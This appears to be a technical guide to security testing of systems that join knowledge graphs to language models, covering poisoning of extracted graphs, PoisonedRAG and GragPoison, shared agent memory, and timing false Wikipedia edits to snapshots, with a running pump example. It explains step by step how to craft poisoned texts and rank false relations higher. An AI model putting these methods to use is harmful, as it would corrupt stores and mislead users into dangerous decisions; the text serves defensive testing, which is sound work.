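# Attacks on the interface between symbolic knowledge stores and language models

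## How knowledge stores and language models are connected

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one word fragment at a time. What it learns in training is stored in its numerical weights, where individual facts are hard to look up, date or correct. In a symbolic knowledge store, such as a database, a graph of facts or a set of logical rules, each item has a definite form, and an editor can change one without changing the others. Companies and researchers connect the two so that a model can answer from facts that are private, recent or too numerous to fit in a prompt.

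The interface between a knowledge store and a language model consists of the steps at which content passes between them. Text turns into stored facts, a question turns into a search or a formal query, and stored facts turn back into text. Each step is a translation that often changes the meaning slightly. An attacker without access to the model's weights or the database server may still be able to supply the input to one of these steps, so the interface needs its own security test.

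### Basic concepts

Suppose a maintenance team keeps two facts about its equipment:

- (Site A, uses, Pump P4)
- (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 6 bar)

A triple is a stored fact with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which labelled links join the entities. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) concede that the definition is contentious and adopt an inclusive one: a graph of data intended to gather and convey knowledge about the real world.

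To answer the question "What is the pressure limit at Site A?", software needs both triples. It follows "uses" from Site A to Pump P4, then "maximum pressure" from Pump P4 to the answer, 6 bar. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls such a chain a reasoning path. The relations without the entities, (uses, maximum pressure), form a relation path, which software can try from any other site.

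Hogan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of schema. A validating schema sets out how data should look and is used to check existing data. For example, it might require every pump to have exactly one maximum pressure, given as a number with a unit. A semantic schema sets out what the terms mean, which lets software infer new data. An ontology does the same in more depth, with general statements such as "every pump is a piece of equipment", from which software can derive that Pump P4 is equipment. Testers need to know which kind of schema they are looking at, because a semantic schema on its own doesn't reject bad data. If it declares that whatever follows "uses" is equipment, and somebody enters (Site A, uses, Tuesday), the software accepts the entry and infers that Tuesday is a piece of equipment.

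Graphs and databases also often differ in how they treat missing facts. Under the open-world assumption, which suits incomplete graphs, a missing triple means "unknown". Many classical databases instead use the closed-world assumption and treat a missing record as "false". If the store lists one pump at Site A, a closed-world system concludes that the site has no others.

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, a passage or an entity, arranged so that similar things lie close together. A search should therefore be able to match "pressure limit" with "maximum pressure" although the words differ. Some embeddings represent whole triples. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, TransE, which treats a relation as a movement through the number space. Adding the vector for "uses" to the vector for Site A should give a point near the vector for Pump P4.

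Entity resolution means deciding that two mentions name the same thing, such as "P4" in a work order and "feed pump 4" in an email, and merging them into one node. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on personal assistants, shows that this is hard in ordinary life too, with the example of a user's mother whom one source calls "mom" while others use her legal name or another family term. It is just as easy to merge two different things that share a name. Hogan and colleagues imagine a tourist board that combines its graph of Chile with a graph of Cuba. Both contain a node called Santiago, so the combined graph has one city in two countries. Globally unique identifiers prevent this clash where the data has them.

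Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches outside material for a question and places it in the model's prompt. The usual form, which *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) calls vector RAG, retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. For the engineer, that might be a page of the pump manual. The model then answers using both the question and the page.

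### Four designs

KG-RAG works from a curated graph such as Wikidata, whose triples people or their scripts enter directly. A retriever picks a small part of the graph that is relevant to the question, the software usually writes those triples into the prompt as text, and the model answers. Systems differ mostly in the retriever, as four examples compared by Zhao and colleagues illustrate. RoG has a language model propose relation paths, then looks for paths in the graph that match them. GCR lists the paths up to a set length from the entity in the question and restricts a model to generating only those paths. SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately, using a small network that also considers the triple's distance from the question's entity. G-retriever finds the entities and relations whose embeddings best match the question, joins them into a connected subgraph, and feeds it to the model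 as a learned vector, which a filter that reads prompt text cannot inspect.

GraphRAG replaces the human editors with a model. (The literature is loose here, and many papers also use "GraphRAG" for systems over curated graphs.) Edge and colleagues, who built Microsoft GraphRAG, set out these steps:

1. Software cuts the documents into chunks. Longer chunks need fewer model calls, but the model then misses more of what stands early in each chunk.
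2. A language model lists the important entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. It can also write out "claims", meaning factual statements about events, dates and dealings.
3. Mentions with exactly the same name become one node. The system merges and summarises their descriptions, and the number of times a relationship turned up becomes the weight of its edge.
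4. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into nested communities of closely linked entities, and the model writes a report on each community.
5. For a broad question ("What are the main themes?"), the model drafts partial answers from batches of reports, scores each draft from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, and combines the best into a final answer.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how narrow questions are instead handled by a local search, which gathers the entities, relations, text chunks and community reports most relevant to the question and gives them all to the model. The paper's example, "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?", has the same structure as the pump question. It leads from Stuxnet to DLL Injection, a technique the malware uses, and then to a mitigation for that technique.

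Agents, meaning model-based systems that carry out tasks over many steps or sessions, use text-derived graphs as memory. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces such a memory to four operations: write, read, update and delete. Unlike GraphRAG over a fixed set of documents, the memory is written from ordinary conversation. Zep is a commercial example, and its developers' paper, *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025), describes how its graph engine, Graphiti, does this. Each new message goes to a language model along with the four before it, and the model extracts entities. Software turns each entity's name into a vector, searches the graph by vector and by keyword for nodes that might be the same entity, and passes the candidates to the model, which identifies any duplicates. When it finds one, the system writes an updated name and summary for the node.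 Graphiti handles facts similarly, but the model also compares each new fact with related old ones. Where two contradict each other over the same period, the old fact expires when the new one begins, so Graphiti consistently favours the newer information. If a chat message states that Pump P4 now has a maximum of 16 bar, and the steps work as designed, the 6 bar fact expires.

To answer a question, Zep searches by vector, by keyword and by following links, then reorders the results. It fills a template with facts, their date ranges and summaries of the entities, and this text goes into the agent's prompt.

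In the third design the model never picks out facts at all. It writes a query, and the database does the selecting. SQL is the standard language for tables; SPARQL and Cypher serve graphs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both, alongside translation from ordinary language, among the ways agents query a knowledge graph. Liu and Xu (2025), in *NLI4DB*, divide the translation into preprocessing (splitting and tagging the words), understanding (working out which tables and values they refer to) and translation proper, which puts the matched elements into the SELECT, FROM and WHERE parts of the query. For the engineer's question the result might be:

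```
SELECT p.max_pressure_bar
FROM site_equipment s, pumps p
WHERE s.site = 'Site A' AND s.pump_id = p.id
```

The database returns 6, and the model turns that into a sentence. Some developers don't let the model write the queries. Zep, for example, adds new entities and facts to its graph with Cypher queries that its developers wrote beforehand. Rasmussen and colleagues say they chose this to keep formats consistent and reduce hallucination.

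The fourth design gives the reasoning to a fixed program. A neural network reads raw input and supplies symbols; rules that people wrote do the rest. In the best-known research system, DeepProbLog, the network is typically an image classifier, so this is a neighbour of the language-model designs, but the joint has the same form. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, explain it with addition. The network looks at two pictures of handwritten digits and gives a probability for each possible digit in each picture. The program adds. Its probability that the sum is 7 is the total, over every pair of digits that makes 7, of the first digit's probability times the second's:

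P(sum = 7) = Σₐ P(first = a) × P(second = 7 − a)

In training, the system is given only the correct sums, not labels for the individual digits, and the error signal passes back through the arithmetic into the network. For the plant, a network could read the label on a photographed pump, and a rule could state that a site's limit is the maximum pressure of the pump it uses. If the network misreads P4 as P9, the system will apply the rule correctly but derive the limit for the wrong pump.

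### Four stages of translation

The same four kinds of translation recur across these designs, though few systems use all of them.

| Stage | From | To | Pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Text or other raw input | Stored facts or symbols | "Site A runs a P4" becomes (Site A, uses, Pump P4) |
| Retrieval | Question | Relevant facts | The two triples |
| Query writing | Question | Formal query | The SQL query above |
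| Answering | Facts or query results | Answer | "The pressure limit at Site A is 6 bar." |

Building a graph from text compresses the text. Suppose the manual has the sentence "With the steel housing, the P4 tolerates up to 6 bar." The triple keeps the number and drops the housing. Extraction can also add information. Edge and colleagues give a sample passage about NeoChip, an invented chipmaker that has just begun trading on an exchange. In the passage, Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016. Their sample extraction contains the relationship "Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded," but the passage gives no end date for the ownership. The end date is a sensible guess, but once in the graph it looks like any other stored fact. Edge and colleagues acknowledge this, calling extraction a form of abstractive summarisation, whose output may not appear explicitly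 in the source.

Studies differ on how much information is lost when text is turned into a graph. Mo and colleagues took 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, written by a language model, listed 15 facts from each, and had a model judge whether each fact followed from the part of the graph that a search returned. On average, 66.07% of the facts did so with graphs from KGGen running on GPT-4o, compared with 47.80% for Microsoft GraphRAG and 29.84% for OpenIE, an older extractor that does not use a large language model. These figures come from KGGen's own developers, and some facts counted as lost may be in the graph but missed by the search. *Integrating Chain-of-Thought into Generative Retrieval* (2026) reports that, on four question-answering datasets, a search over extracted triples found the right documents almost as often as a search over the original text. The two results are compatible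 because a few triples can be enough to identify a document even when many of its statements, and most of its conditions, are missing. For a security test, the loss of single statements matters more, because the engineer's question depends on one number.

Building the graph also involves merging different names for the same entity, a step called entity resolution. *Less is More* (2025) offers a proof that, without this step, graph-based RAG does no better than plain RAG with the same prompting and generation steps, because nothing links the separate triples. If the store has "Pump P4" in one triple and "P-4" in the other, the path from Site A to 6 bar is broken. Edge and colleagues, who match names by exact spelling, argue that duplicates usually end up in the same community and so appear together in its report. This helps more with broad questions than with questions that need a particular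 link. Looser matching can merge names that mean different things. KGGen, which uses a model to group names, treated "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses" as one concept, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs still suffer from merging too much or too little. As of July 2026, *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traced many of the errors in HippoRAG, a graph memory for language models, and in similar systems to entity extraction, which comes before the graph search.

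Retrieval determines which facts the model receives. One common rule starts from the entities in the question and takes everything within k links. With k = 1, a search from Site A reaches Pump P4 but not its pressure, which is one link further. Setting k = 2 retrieves the pressure, but also everything else within two links of the site, which can be a lot if the site has many links. The retriever then ranks the results by similarity to the question or by how many links each entity has, and drops those that rank low. Similarity is only a rough measure of relevance, since a triple about minimum pressure would probably also score well. If a fact is missing from the results, the model can't tell whether the store lacks it or the retriever left it out.

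Writing a query means turning loose words into exact conditions. "Pressure limit" has to become a particular column, and "at Site A" a particular join between tables. If Site A also had a Pump P5 with a maximum of 4 bar, the safe limit for a shared line would be 4 bar, but a query for the highest value would return 6. The database would raise no error because the query is valid SQL. Liu and Xu count this among the field's open problems because the opacity of language models makes it hard to establish whether a result matches what the user meant.

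To answer a question, the system turns stored knowledge back into prose, usually in a prompt for the model. Zep keeps the original messages and links each fact to its source, but the text it assembles for the model consists of extracted facts and summaries. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus doing the extraction and found that a search also returns fact sentences that the system composed, without the raw content. The model therefore doesn't see odd phrasing in the original that might have made a reader suspicious. The prompt also puts stored text into the same stream of words as the operator's instructions, and the model draws on what it learned in training. Zhao and colleagues observed models setting aside false triples because of that prior knowledge, but it will not help much with the private facts that are often the reason for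 having a store.

The engineer's answer also contains an unrecorded step. Neither triple gives a pressure limit for the site. "The pressure limit at Site A is 6 bar" follows only if the pump has the lowest pressure limit in the installation and the store lists all the equipment. The model made both assumptions without marking them.

### A triple can be well formed and false

Most checks examine only the input or only the output of a translation between text and graph. A filter that screens documents before extraction would find no statement in the NeoChip passage about when the ownership ended, because the model adds that statement later, when it writes the graph. A validating schema checks the triple but not the sentence it came from.

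If an attacker changes the pump's maximum pressure in the example from 6 bar to 16 bar, the store contains (Pump P4, maximum pressure, 16 bar). The schema accepts this entry because the pump and the relation exist and the value is a number with a permitted unit. The retriever returns it because it is relevant. An SQL query over the same data runs without error, and a fixed rule validly derives 16 bar. The model then reports the figure and can cite a stored fact in support. An engineer who trusts the answer may set a 6 bar pump to 16 bar.

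Zhao and colleagues designed their attack to stay inside these limits. Every triple it inserts uses only entities and relations that the graph already contains. In their illustration, adding one edge between Manchester and England, which looks like ordinary geography, can lead a KG-RAG system to answer "United Kingdom" when asked which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in.

Knowledge-graph researchers call the missing check validation. *Knowledge Graph Validation* (Huaman, Kärle and Fensel, 2020) defines it as deciding whether a statement is correct and corresponds to the real world. The paper sorts errors by whether the affected statement gives an entity's type, gives a property's value, or says that two entities are the same. Faulty merging produces errors of the last kind, for which the paper reported no validation method as of 2020. The tools it reviewed for the other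 kinds look either for supporting paths within the same graph or for outside sources such as web pages. Supporting paths are weak evidence if the attacker could have written them too. For Pump P4, the deciding evidence is the manufacturer's data sheet, which is not used when checking the triple's form.

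## Deciding who could attack the system and where

A threat model describes in writing who could attack a system, what they can reach and see, and what they would want from it. It comes before testing because an attack that looks impressive in the laboratory may require access that nobody outside the company has, while a cruder one may require only a chat account.

### Tracing the routes in

The tester starts at the store and works backwards, listing every person and program with permission to write to it, including bulk imports and scripts that merge duplicates, and finding out where each gets its content. In the pump example, perhaps only an extraction program can write to the graph, but it reads a shared folder where a colleague saves suppliers' email attachments. Anyone who can send a convincing email in a supplier's name therefore has a route into the graph.

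An attacker can bypass the store through questions, which go straight to the retriever or the query writer, or through training data, which shapes the models that extract facts, compute embeddings and write answers.

For each route the tester records:

- who controls the content, meaning everyone who can change it without somebody else's approval
- what those people can see of the store, the search results and the answers
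- which of the four stages (construction, retrieval, query writing, answering) the content reaches first
- how long a false item would survive, including in copies

An attacker who can see results can improve an attack by trial and error. Many systems show the passages behind an answer so that users can check it, and an attacker can use those passages to learn which wording is more likely to be retrieved.

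The tester then confirms the list with a trial. In a copy of the system, they send a harmless invented item along each route, such as a "Pump TEST-1" with a limit of 1 bar, and ask about it from a different account. If the answer is 1 bar, the route is open. For a public source, the tester should alter a local copy, not the live site. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, made no edits to Wikipedia when they studied how to poison it, and accepted less accurate measurements as a result.

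### Six kinds of access

Published attacks differ widely in what they require of an attacker. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding on a typical private system.

| Access | What the attacker needs | Stage reached first |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a question | Permission to ask questions | Retrieval or query writing |
| Chatting with a shared memory | An ordinary account, and a memory that serves other users too | Construction |
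| Contributing documents | A way into a folder, mailbox or website that the system reads | Construction |
| Editing triples | Permission to edit the graph | Retrieval |
| Supplying training data | Content in a dataset before a developer trains on it | Whichever stage uses the trained model |
| Inside access to the graph | A staff account or control of a component that handles the graph | Retrieval |

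The order of difficulty can change with the attacker's target. Rewording a question takes almost no effort when attackers ask it themselves, for example to extract private facts. To spoil somebody else's answer, they must change that person's question on its way to the system or supply the wording, perhaps in a template that colleagues copy. This difference matters when reading *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), because all its attackers reword the question, although they range from an outside user who sees search rankings to an insider who deletes triples.

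*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot change the victim's question and has only an ordinary account on a platform whose users share one memory. If each user has a separate memory, that attacker cannot affect anyone else's answers.

Permission to edit triples varies most. Luo and colleagues treat direct graph editing as a stronger assumption than ordinary use. This is right for a company's internal graph, but on Wikidata direct editing is the weaker assumption because anyone can edit without registering.

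Zhao and colleagues let their attacker insert triples but not change or delete them, partly on the grounds that graphs such as Wikidata require extra permissions for editing and deletion. But people without accounts do both on Wikidata. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, collected about 4.8 million human edits from September 2021 to September 2023. People without accounts made 24% of the edits that changed existing content and 14% of those that removed it. These shares are probably too high, because the sample keeps every reverted edit that passed its filters but only a fraction of the others.

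A test of a system that draws on Wikidata should therefore include changed and deleted triples. If an attacker adds a 16 bar limit for Pump P4, somebody may notice that it conflicts with the existing 6 bar triple, but if the attacker overwrites the 6, the current graph contains no conflict.

Whether the attacker can read the graph is a separate question. Zhao and colleagues assume that their attacker can't see the retriever, the model or the correct answers, but can see the whole graph, which the attack needs to reuse existing entities and relations. This assumption holds for an open graph, which anyone can read. A supplier who can slip a false figure into a manual usually can't see the graph built from it, and would have to guess how the system names its pumps.

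### What the attacker wants

The attacker's most specific goal is to produce a particular wrong answer, such as 16 bar when the engineer asks for the limit at Site A. Causing any wrong answer at all is easier, since the attacker only has to keep the right one from appearing. The harm depends on which wrong answer the engineer gets. An answer of 4 bar wastes some of the pump's capacity, 16 bar may break the pump, and "no limit found" probably leads the engineer to check the manual.

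Papers don't always separate these two goals. Zhao and colleagues define the attacker's objective as a set of answers that doesn't include the correct one, which any error would satisfy, but they choose particular false answers in advance to distinguish the attack's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes. Tang and colleagues aim only to make answers worse. A tester who compares success rates between such papers needs to check which goal each rate measures.

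Disclosure means getting the system to reveal stored facts that the attacker is not allowed to read, such as another supplier's prices. The attacker must see some of the system's output, which the attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study never does. An unauthorised change to the store can also be a goal in its own right. If a chat message causes the 6 bar fact to expire, the change affects every later question about the pump, even those the attacker did not anticipate.

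An attacker who targets an agent may want it to take a wrong action. Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stores a forged convention about a tool's settings during one user's session and applies it in another's. At the plant, the agent might set the regulator to 16 bar without an engineer reading the number.

For each route, the tester should write down which of these goals an attacker could achieve through it and what harm would follow. A route that can only produce "no limit found" may deserve less testing time than one that can change a setting.

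### How quickly open stores repair false edits

Attacks on open graphs depend on a false edit staying in place long enough to be used. The best evidence on whether edits last that long comes from ordinary vandalism.

*Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) examined 24 million manual edits made to Wikidata up to November 2014. Administrators and other privileged users had reverted 103,205 of them, about 0.4%, with a tool meant only for vandalism and test edits. About 86% of the reverted edits came from anonymous users, and about 40% affected structured content such as triples and links to Wikipedia, where the false entries still followed all the formatting rules. Heindorf (2019) explains in *Vandalism Detection in Crowdsourced Knowledge Bases* that Wikidata accepts any statement that fits its data model. For example, one vandal changed Barack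 Obama's type from "human" to "extraterrestrial life".

Reverted edits include only the vandalism that somebody caught. Heindorf and colleagues also checked 1,000 edits that nobody had reverted and found 11 cases of vandalism. At that rate, there would be roughly 260,000 unreverted cases, about twice the roughly 130,000 that the team's checks imply among reverted edits. This estimate rests on only 11 cases, and later editors may have corrected some of them without a formal revert. Still, studies of repair time usually measure reverts, so they leave out the false edits that survive longest.

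These rates are old. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Crescenzi, Fernández and colleagues, 2017) reports that the share of vandalism fell sharply around April 2015, apparently because there were fewer malicious edits to labels, descriptions and aliases. The overall rate from 2014 is therefore probably too high for later years, but we can infer little from the fall about false triples.

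More recently, Trokhymovych and colleagues found that vandalism of non-English text on Wikidata lasts more than twice as long as vandalism of English text, though they don't give absolute repair times. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second. To catch 99% of the vandalism in the test data, volunteer reviewers would have to check 55% of the edits with Wikidata's production detector, compared with 29% with the team's new detector. The team published its code and data, and acknowledges that attackers could use them to design edits that escape detection.

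Average revert times can also mislead. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis of revert time and number changes over time for wikidata*, a developer's first results left out reverts that took more than 48 hours, but an attacker would hope for a revert that slow.

Researchers have measured in minutes and hours how long bad edits last on Wikipedia, which has similar editing tools and many of the same editors. Cobb (2009), in *Study of vandalism survival times*, found that vandalism on the English edition lasted a median of four minutes, though some subtle vandalism lasted for months or years. In Carlini and colleagues' data for January 2021 to June 2022, about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker has a fair chance of keeping a false statement up for an hour but will usually fail to keep it up for a week.

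### Timing an edit to a snapshot

An edit that stays up for only an hour can be enough for an attack, because many users of open data download a snapshot and never read the live site. If the edit is present when the snapshot is taken, it stays in that copy even after editors repair the page.

Carlini and colleagues worked out how well an attacker could time this. Wikipedia publishes the moment at which each snapshot starts, and its programs then copy articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed. An article's delay after the start is therefore about the same each time:

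tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here tᵢ is the time at which the software copies article i, t₀ is the time the snapshot begins, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. The attacker estimates the earlier copying time by checking which edits in the public history made it into that snapshot. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the actual copying time. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, while one made too early gives editors time to revert it. The team estimated that an attacker who best balanced these risks could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other language editions they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

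As the team says, blocks and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these totals. However, somebody who wants to alter one article can try again at every snapshot, and the estimate does not include these repeated attempts.

The study is about text for training models, but a knowledge graph built from periodic downloads has the same weakness. Suppose the pump team imports a public wiki once a month, and a false 16 bar figure is online during one import. Even if the wiki's editors fix it four minutes later, the team's store will have the false figure until the next import, and possibly longer if the import only adds facts. Testers should therefore measure how long a correction takes to reach the store, as well as how quickly the source's editors make it.

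### Demonstrated access and documented attacks

False edits to open knowledge stores have reached real products. Heindorf lists three cases: Apple's Siri called Angela Merkel a pig, a Yahoo information panel described Barack Obama as the founder of ISIS, and Google's panels insulted the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team. Trokhymovych and colleagues add that in 2017 iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem were told "Despacito", after somebody vandalised the country's Wikidata entry.

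None of these accounts mentions a language model. The products seem to have passed on stored facts directly, and the edits look more like pranks than attempts to cause a particular decision. The accounts show that a false statement in an open store can reach a large audience, but not how a model would treat it.

The experiments on language models cover that later part of the route, using false content that researchers placed in test systems. None of the works discussed here documents a real attack on a deployed system that joins a knowledge graph to a language model. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because the works are not surveys of incidents, and news outlets are much less likely to report a subtle error, such as a pump limit that is wrong by 10 bar, than an insult to a chancellor.

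Carlini and colleagues did check whether anyone had used another attack they devised. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain decides what later users download from it. In a local simulation, the team replaced 1,000 images from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. An image model newly trained on the altered data misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. The team found no sign of the attack in LAION-400M, a large public dataset, but images had changed on more than 4 million domains, and they could inspect only a few thousand of them. The same attack could work on a system that re-downloads manuals from a supplier's web address after the domain has expired.

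### An access table for Pump P4

Suppose the maintenance team's store has three sources. A model extracts facts from supplier manuals, a script imports triples from a public wiki each month, and a shared memory like Graphiti's saves facts from users' chats.

| Source | Who can change it | What they can see | Stage reached first | Likely goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier manual | The supplier's staff, or anyone who controls the mailbox or web address it comes from | The manual, but normally not the graph or the answers | Construction | A chosen wrong limit |
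| Public wiki | Anyone | The wiki's facts and edit history, but not the team's private facts | Retrieval, because the triples arrive ready-made | A chosen wrong limit, or a missing one |
| User chats | Any employee or contractor with an account | Answers, and any sources shown with them | Construction for statements; retrieval or query writing for questions | A changed fact, disclosure, or a wrong action by an agent |

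Chats should come first in the test plan because one ordinary account is enough to write to the store and see the effect. If the memory favours newer facts, a remark in conversation may also replace the manual's value of 6 bar. For the wiki, the tester can add a false triple to a local copy just before an import, correct it just afterwards, and see how long the store keeps the false value.

The manual is the hardest of the three for an outsider to change. The team would also use it to settle a disagreement between the other two, so if the manual is false, the tester needs other evidence, such as the rating plate on the pump.

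## Testing a text-derived graph against false documents

A false sentence in a supplier's manual can change an answer about Pump P4 only if the extraction model turns it into entities and relations, the retriever selects them for the question, and the answering model chooses the false fact over the true one. The attacks below all add new documents, unlike the one in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), which edits documents already in the system. Testers can try each attack on a copy of the system, using made-up facts.

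### PoisonedRAG, the baseline

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, designed an attack on systems that search plain text, and later studies use it as their baseline. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds five short texts to the collection without seeing what else is in it or having any access to the answering model. Each text has to meet two conditions:

- Retrieval: the search must return the text for the chosen question.
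- Generation: a model that reads only this text must give the attacker's answer.

The attacker writes a separate part for each condition and joins them. A language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, drafts about 30 words supporting the wrong answer. The attacker gives the draft to a model as its only context and asks for another draft if the model doesn't produce the wrong answer. On average this took fewer than three drafts. The attacker puts the question itself in front of the draft, because no other text resembles the question more closely. For the pump, the false text would begin "What is the pressure limit at Site A?" and continue with a sentence or two giving the limit as 16 bar.

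With PaLM 2 answering from a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, a public test set. The success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across three test sets and eight models, but the models (PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna) are all several generations old. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output, so an answer that mentioned 16 bar only to reject it would count. When they checked the answers by hand, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose by one percentage point.

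The attack needs both the question and the supporting passage. On Natural Questions, copies of the question alone always reached the model but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. The supporting passage alone produced it 69% of the time.

PoisonedRAG's success also depends on how many of the retrieved passages are the attacker's. The system retrieved five passages, the attacker had added five, and about 96% of those retrieved were the attacker's, so the model seldom received a passage with the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes a rival attack called CorruptRAG, argues that PoisonedRAG works only when more of its texts are retrieved than texts with the correct answer.

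### The same texts against a graph

Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on plain RAG and on two graph systems, Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, an open-source system that searches text chunks as well as an extracted graph. They used GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model and took about 300 multi-step questions from each of four sources: the public test set MuSiQue and three collections they built from geographic, medical and cyber-security material. For each question they added five texts of at most 30 tokens.

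| System | MuSiQue | Geographic | Medical | Cyber-security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 88.4% | 71.6% | 69.5% | 97.4% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 57.6% | 59.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| LightRAG | 59.6% | 61.9% | 56.8% | 63.2% |

Liang and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the correct one as a successful attack, but they don't report how often each system got the same questions wrong without an attack. Plain RAG tends to do worse on questions that need several facts, so part of the gap in success rates may be ordinary error.

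A later experiment mostly removes that doubt. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the response supported the attacker's chosen wrong answer and didn't conflict with it elsewhere. Averaged over three datasets, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 79.8% of questions against plain RAG and 40.1% against the local search of nano-GraphRAG, a simplified open-source version of Microsoft's GraphRAG.

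The attack loses some of its effect during extraction. The model that builds the graph may leave out the false statement, and Liang and colleagues report that it tends to write the accurate description when the true and false versions fall in the same chunk. Putting the question at the front of the false text helps little, since a question rarely contains a complete triple. An attacker who knows the retriever's weights also gains little by tuning the opening words to them, because extraction rewrites or cuts those words. Repetition is probably much less effective too, because five texts that make the same claim can become one relation with a higher weight, whereas plain RAG would show the model five passages.

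A false relation that survives extraction then has to compete for a place in the prompt. Microsoft GraphRAG's local search ranks relations partly by degree, meaning the number of links an entity has:

1. The search selects the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question.
2. It collects every relation that touches at least one of them.
3. It puts relations with both ends among the selected entities ahead of those with only one.
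4. Within each group, it ranks relations by the degrees of the entities at their ends.
5. It ranks communities by how many of the selected entities they contain, and adds the reports on the top ones.

Suppose the graph correctly records (Site A, uses, Pump P4), and a false document adds (Site A, uses, Pump Q7). An engineer asks about the limit at Site A, and the search selects Site A but neither pump. Both relations include Site A, so their ranking depends on how many links each pump has. P4 has twelve, from years of manuals and work orders, and Q7 has one. The true relation therefore ranks higher, and the false one may be left out if the prompt has room for only a few relations.

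The rule favours P4 because people have written about it often, which has little to do with whether Site A uses it. An attacker can exploit this by writing about Q7 often.

When a test document fails to change the answer, the tester should find out where it failed. After rebuilding the graph, they look for the false relation in the graph, then in the text retrieved for the question, then in the answer. If the relation is missing from the graph, it may appear after the next rebuild, because extraction varies from run to run. If it is in the graph but ranked too low to be retrieved, the test shows only that it needed more links. If it reached the prompt and the model still answered with the true fact, the result is evidence about the model.

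### How GragPoison uses shared relations

Liang and colleagues designed GragPoison to overcome these obstacles. The attacker can add text but can't see the existing documents or the graph. The attack has three steps.

To choose which relations to falsify, the attacker lists the target questions and asks a language model to break each into the facts it depends on. Questions about the pressure limit, the service date and the spare seal at Site A all depend on which pump the site uses, so one false relation can make all three answers wrong.

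One attack adds a false relation that competes with a true one. The false relation keeps the head and replaces the tail with something of the same type, so (Site A, uses, Pump P4) gets the rival (Site A, uses, Pump Q7). The text keeps the wording of the true relation except for the swapped name, so it stays similar to any question about that relation. Because the answering model might detect a bare contradiction, the text presents the false relation as a change. It gives a later date than the true fact, states that the old fact no longer holds, and includes a reason, such as a refit.

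**Adding supporting relations.** The attacker invents or borrows more entities (five by default), such as a controller, a seal kit or a service contract, and links each to both Pump Q7 and Site A. Pump Q7 now has at least six links instead of one, so its relations rank higher. If the supporting entities also match the question, they move the community report that contains Pump Q7 up the ranking.

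Choosing the relations is a set-cover problem, in which the attacker looks for the fewest relations that together serve every question. GragPoison uses a greedy procedure that repeatedly takes the relation serving the most questions not yet covered. Suppose the attacker wants to spoil six questions, and three relations each serve more than one of them.

| Question | 1: Site A uses Pump P4 | 2: Pump P4 has Seal S2 | 3: Supplier B makes Seal S2 |
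|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the pressure limit at Site A? | ✓ | | |
| 2. When is Site A's pump due for service? | ✓ | | |
| 3. How hot can the seal in Site A's pump get? | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 4. Which tool removes the seal in Site A's pump? | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 5. Who makes the seal in Pump P4? | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6. Who makes Seal S2? | | | ✓ |

Relation 1 covers four questions, so the procedure selects it first, leaving questions 5 and 6. Relation 2 covers one of these and relation 3 covers both, so the procedure selects relation 3 and stops. Covering all six questions requires two false relations because no single relation covers them all.

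The greedy procedure doesn't always find the smallest set. If relation A served questions 1 to 3, B served 4 to 6 and C served 2 to 5, the procedure would pick C first and then add both A and B, although A and B alone cover all six questions.

The maintenance team can run the same calculation with better data, because it has the real graph and a log of real questions. Relation 1 ranks first, so the team might require a second person to approve any change to it. The team should then repeat the calculation without relation 1 but with all six questions, since an attacker would also look for the next best target. A false version of relation 2 could spoil three questions, and a false version of relation 3 could spoil two. Protecting relations 1 and 2 therefore leaves two questions exposed, while protecting the attacker's original picks, relations 1 and 3, would leave three.

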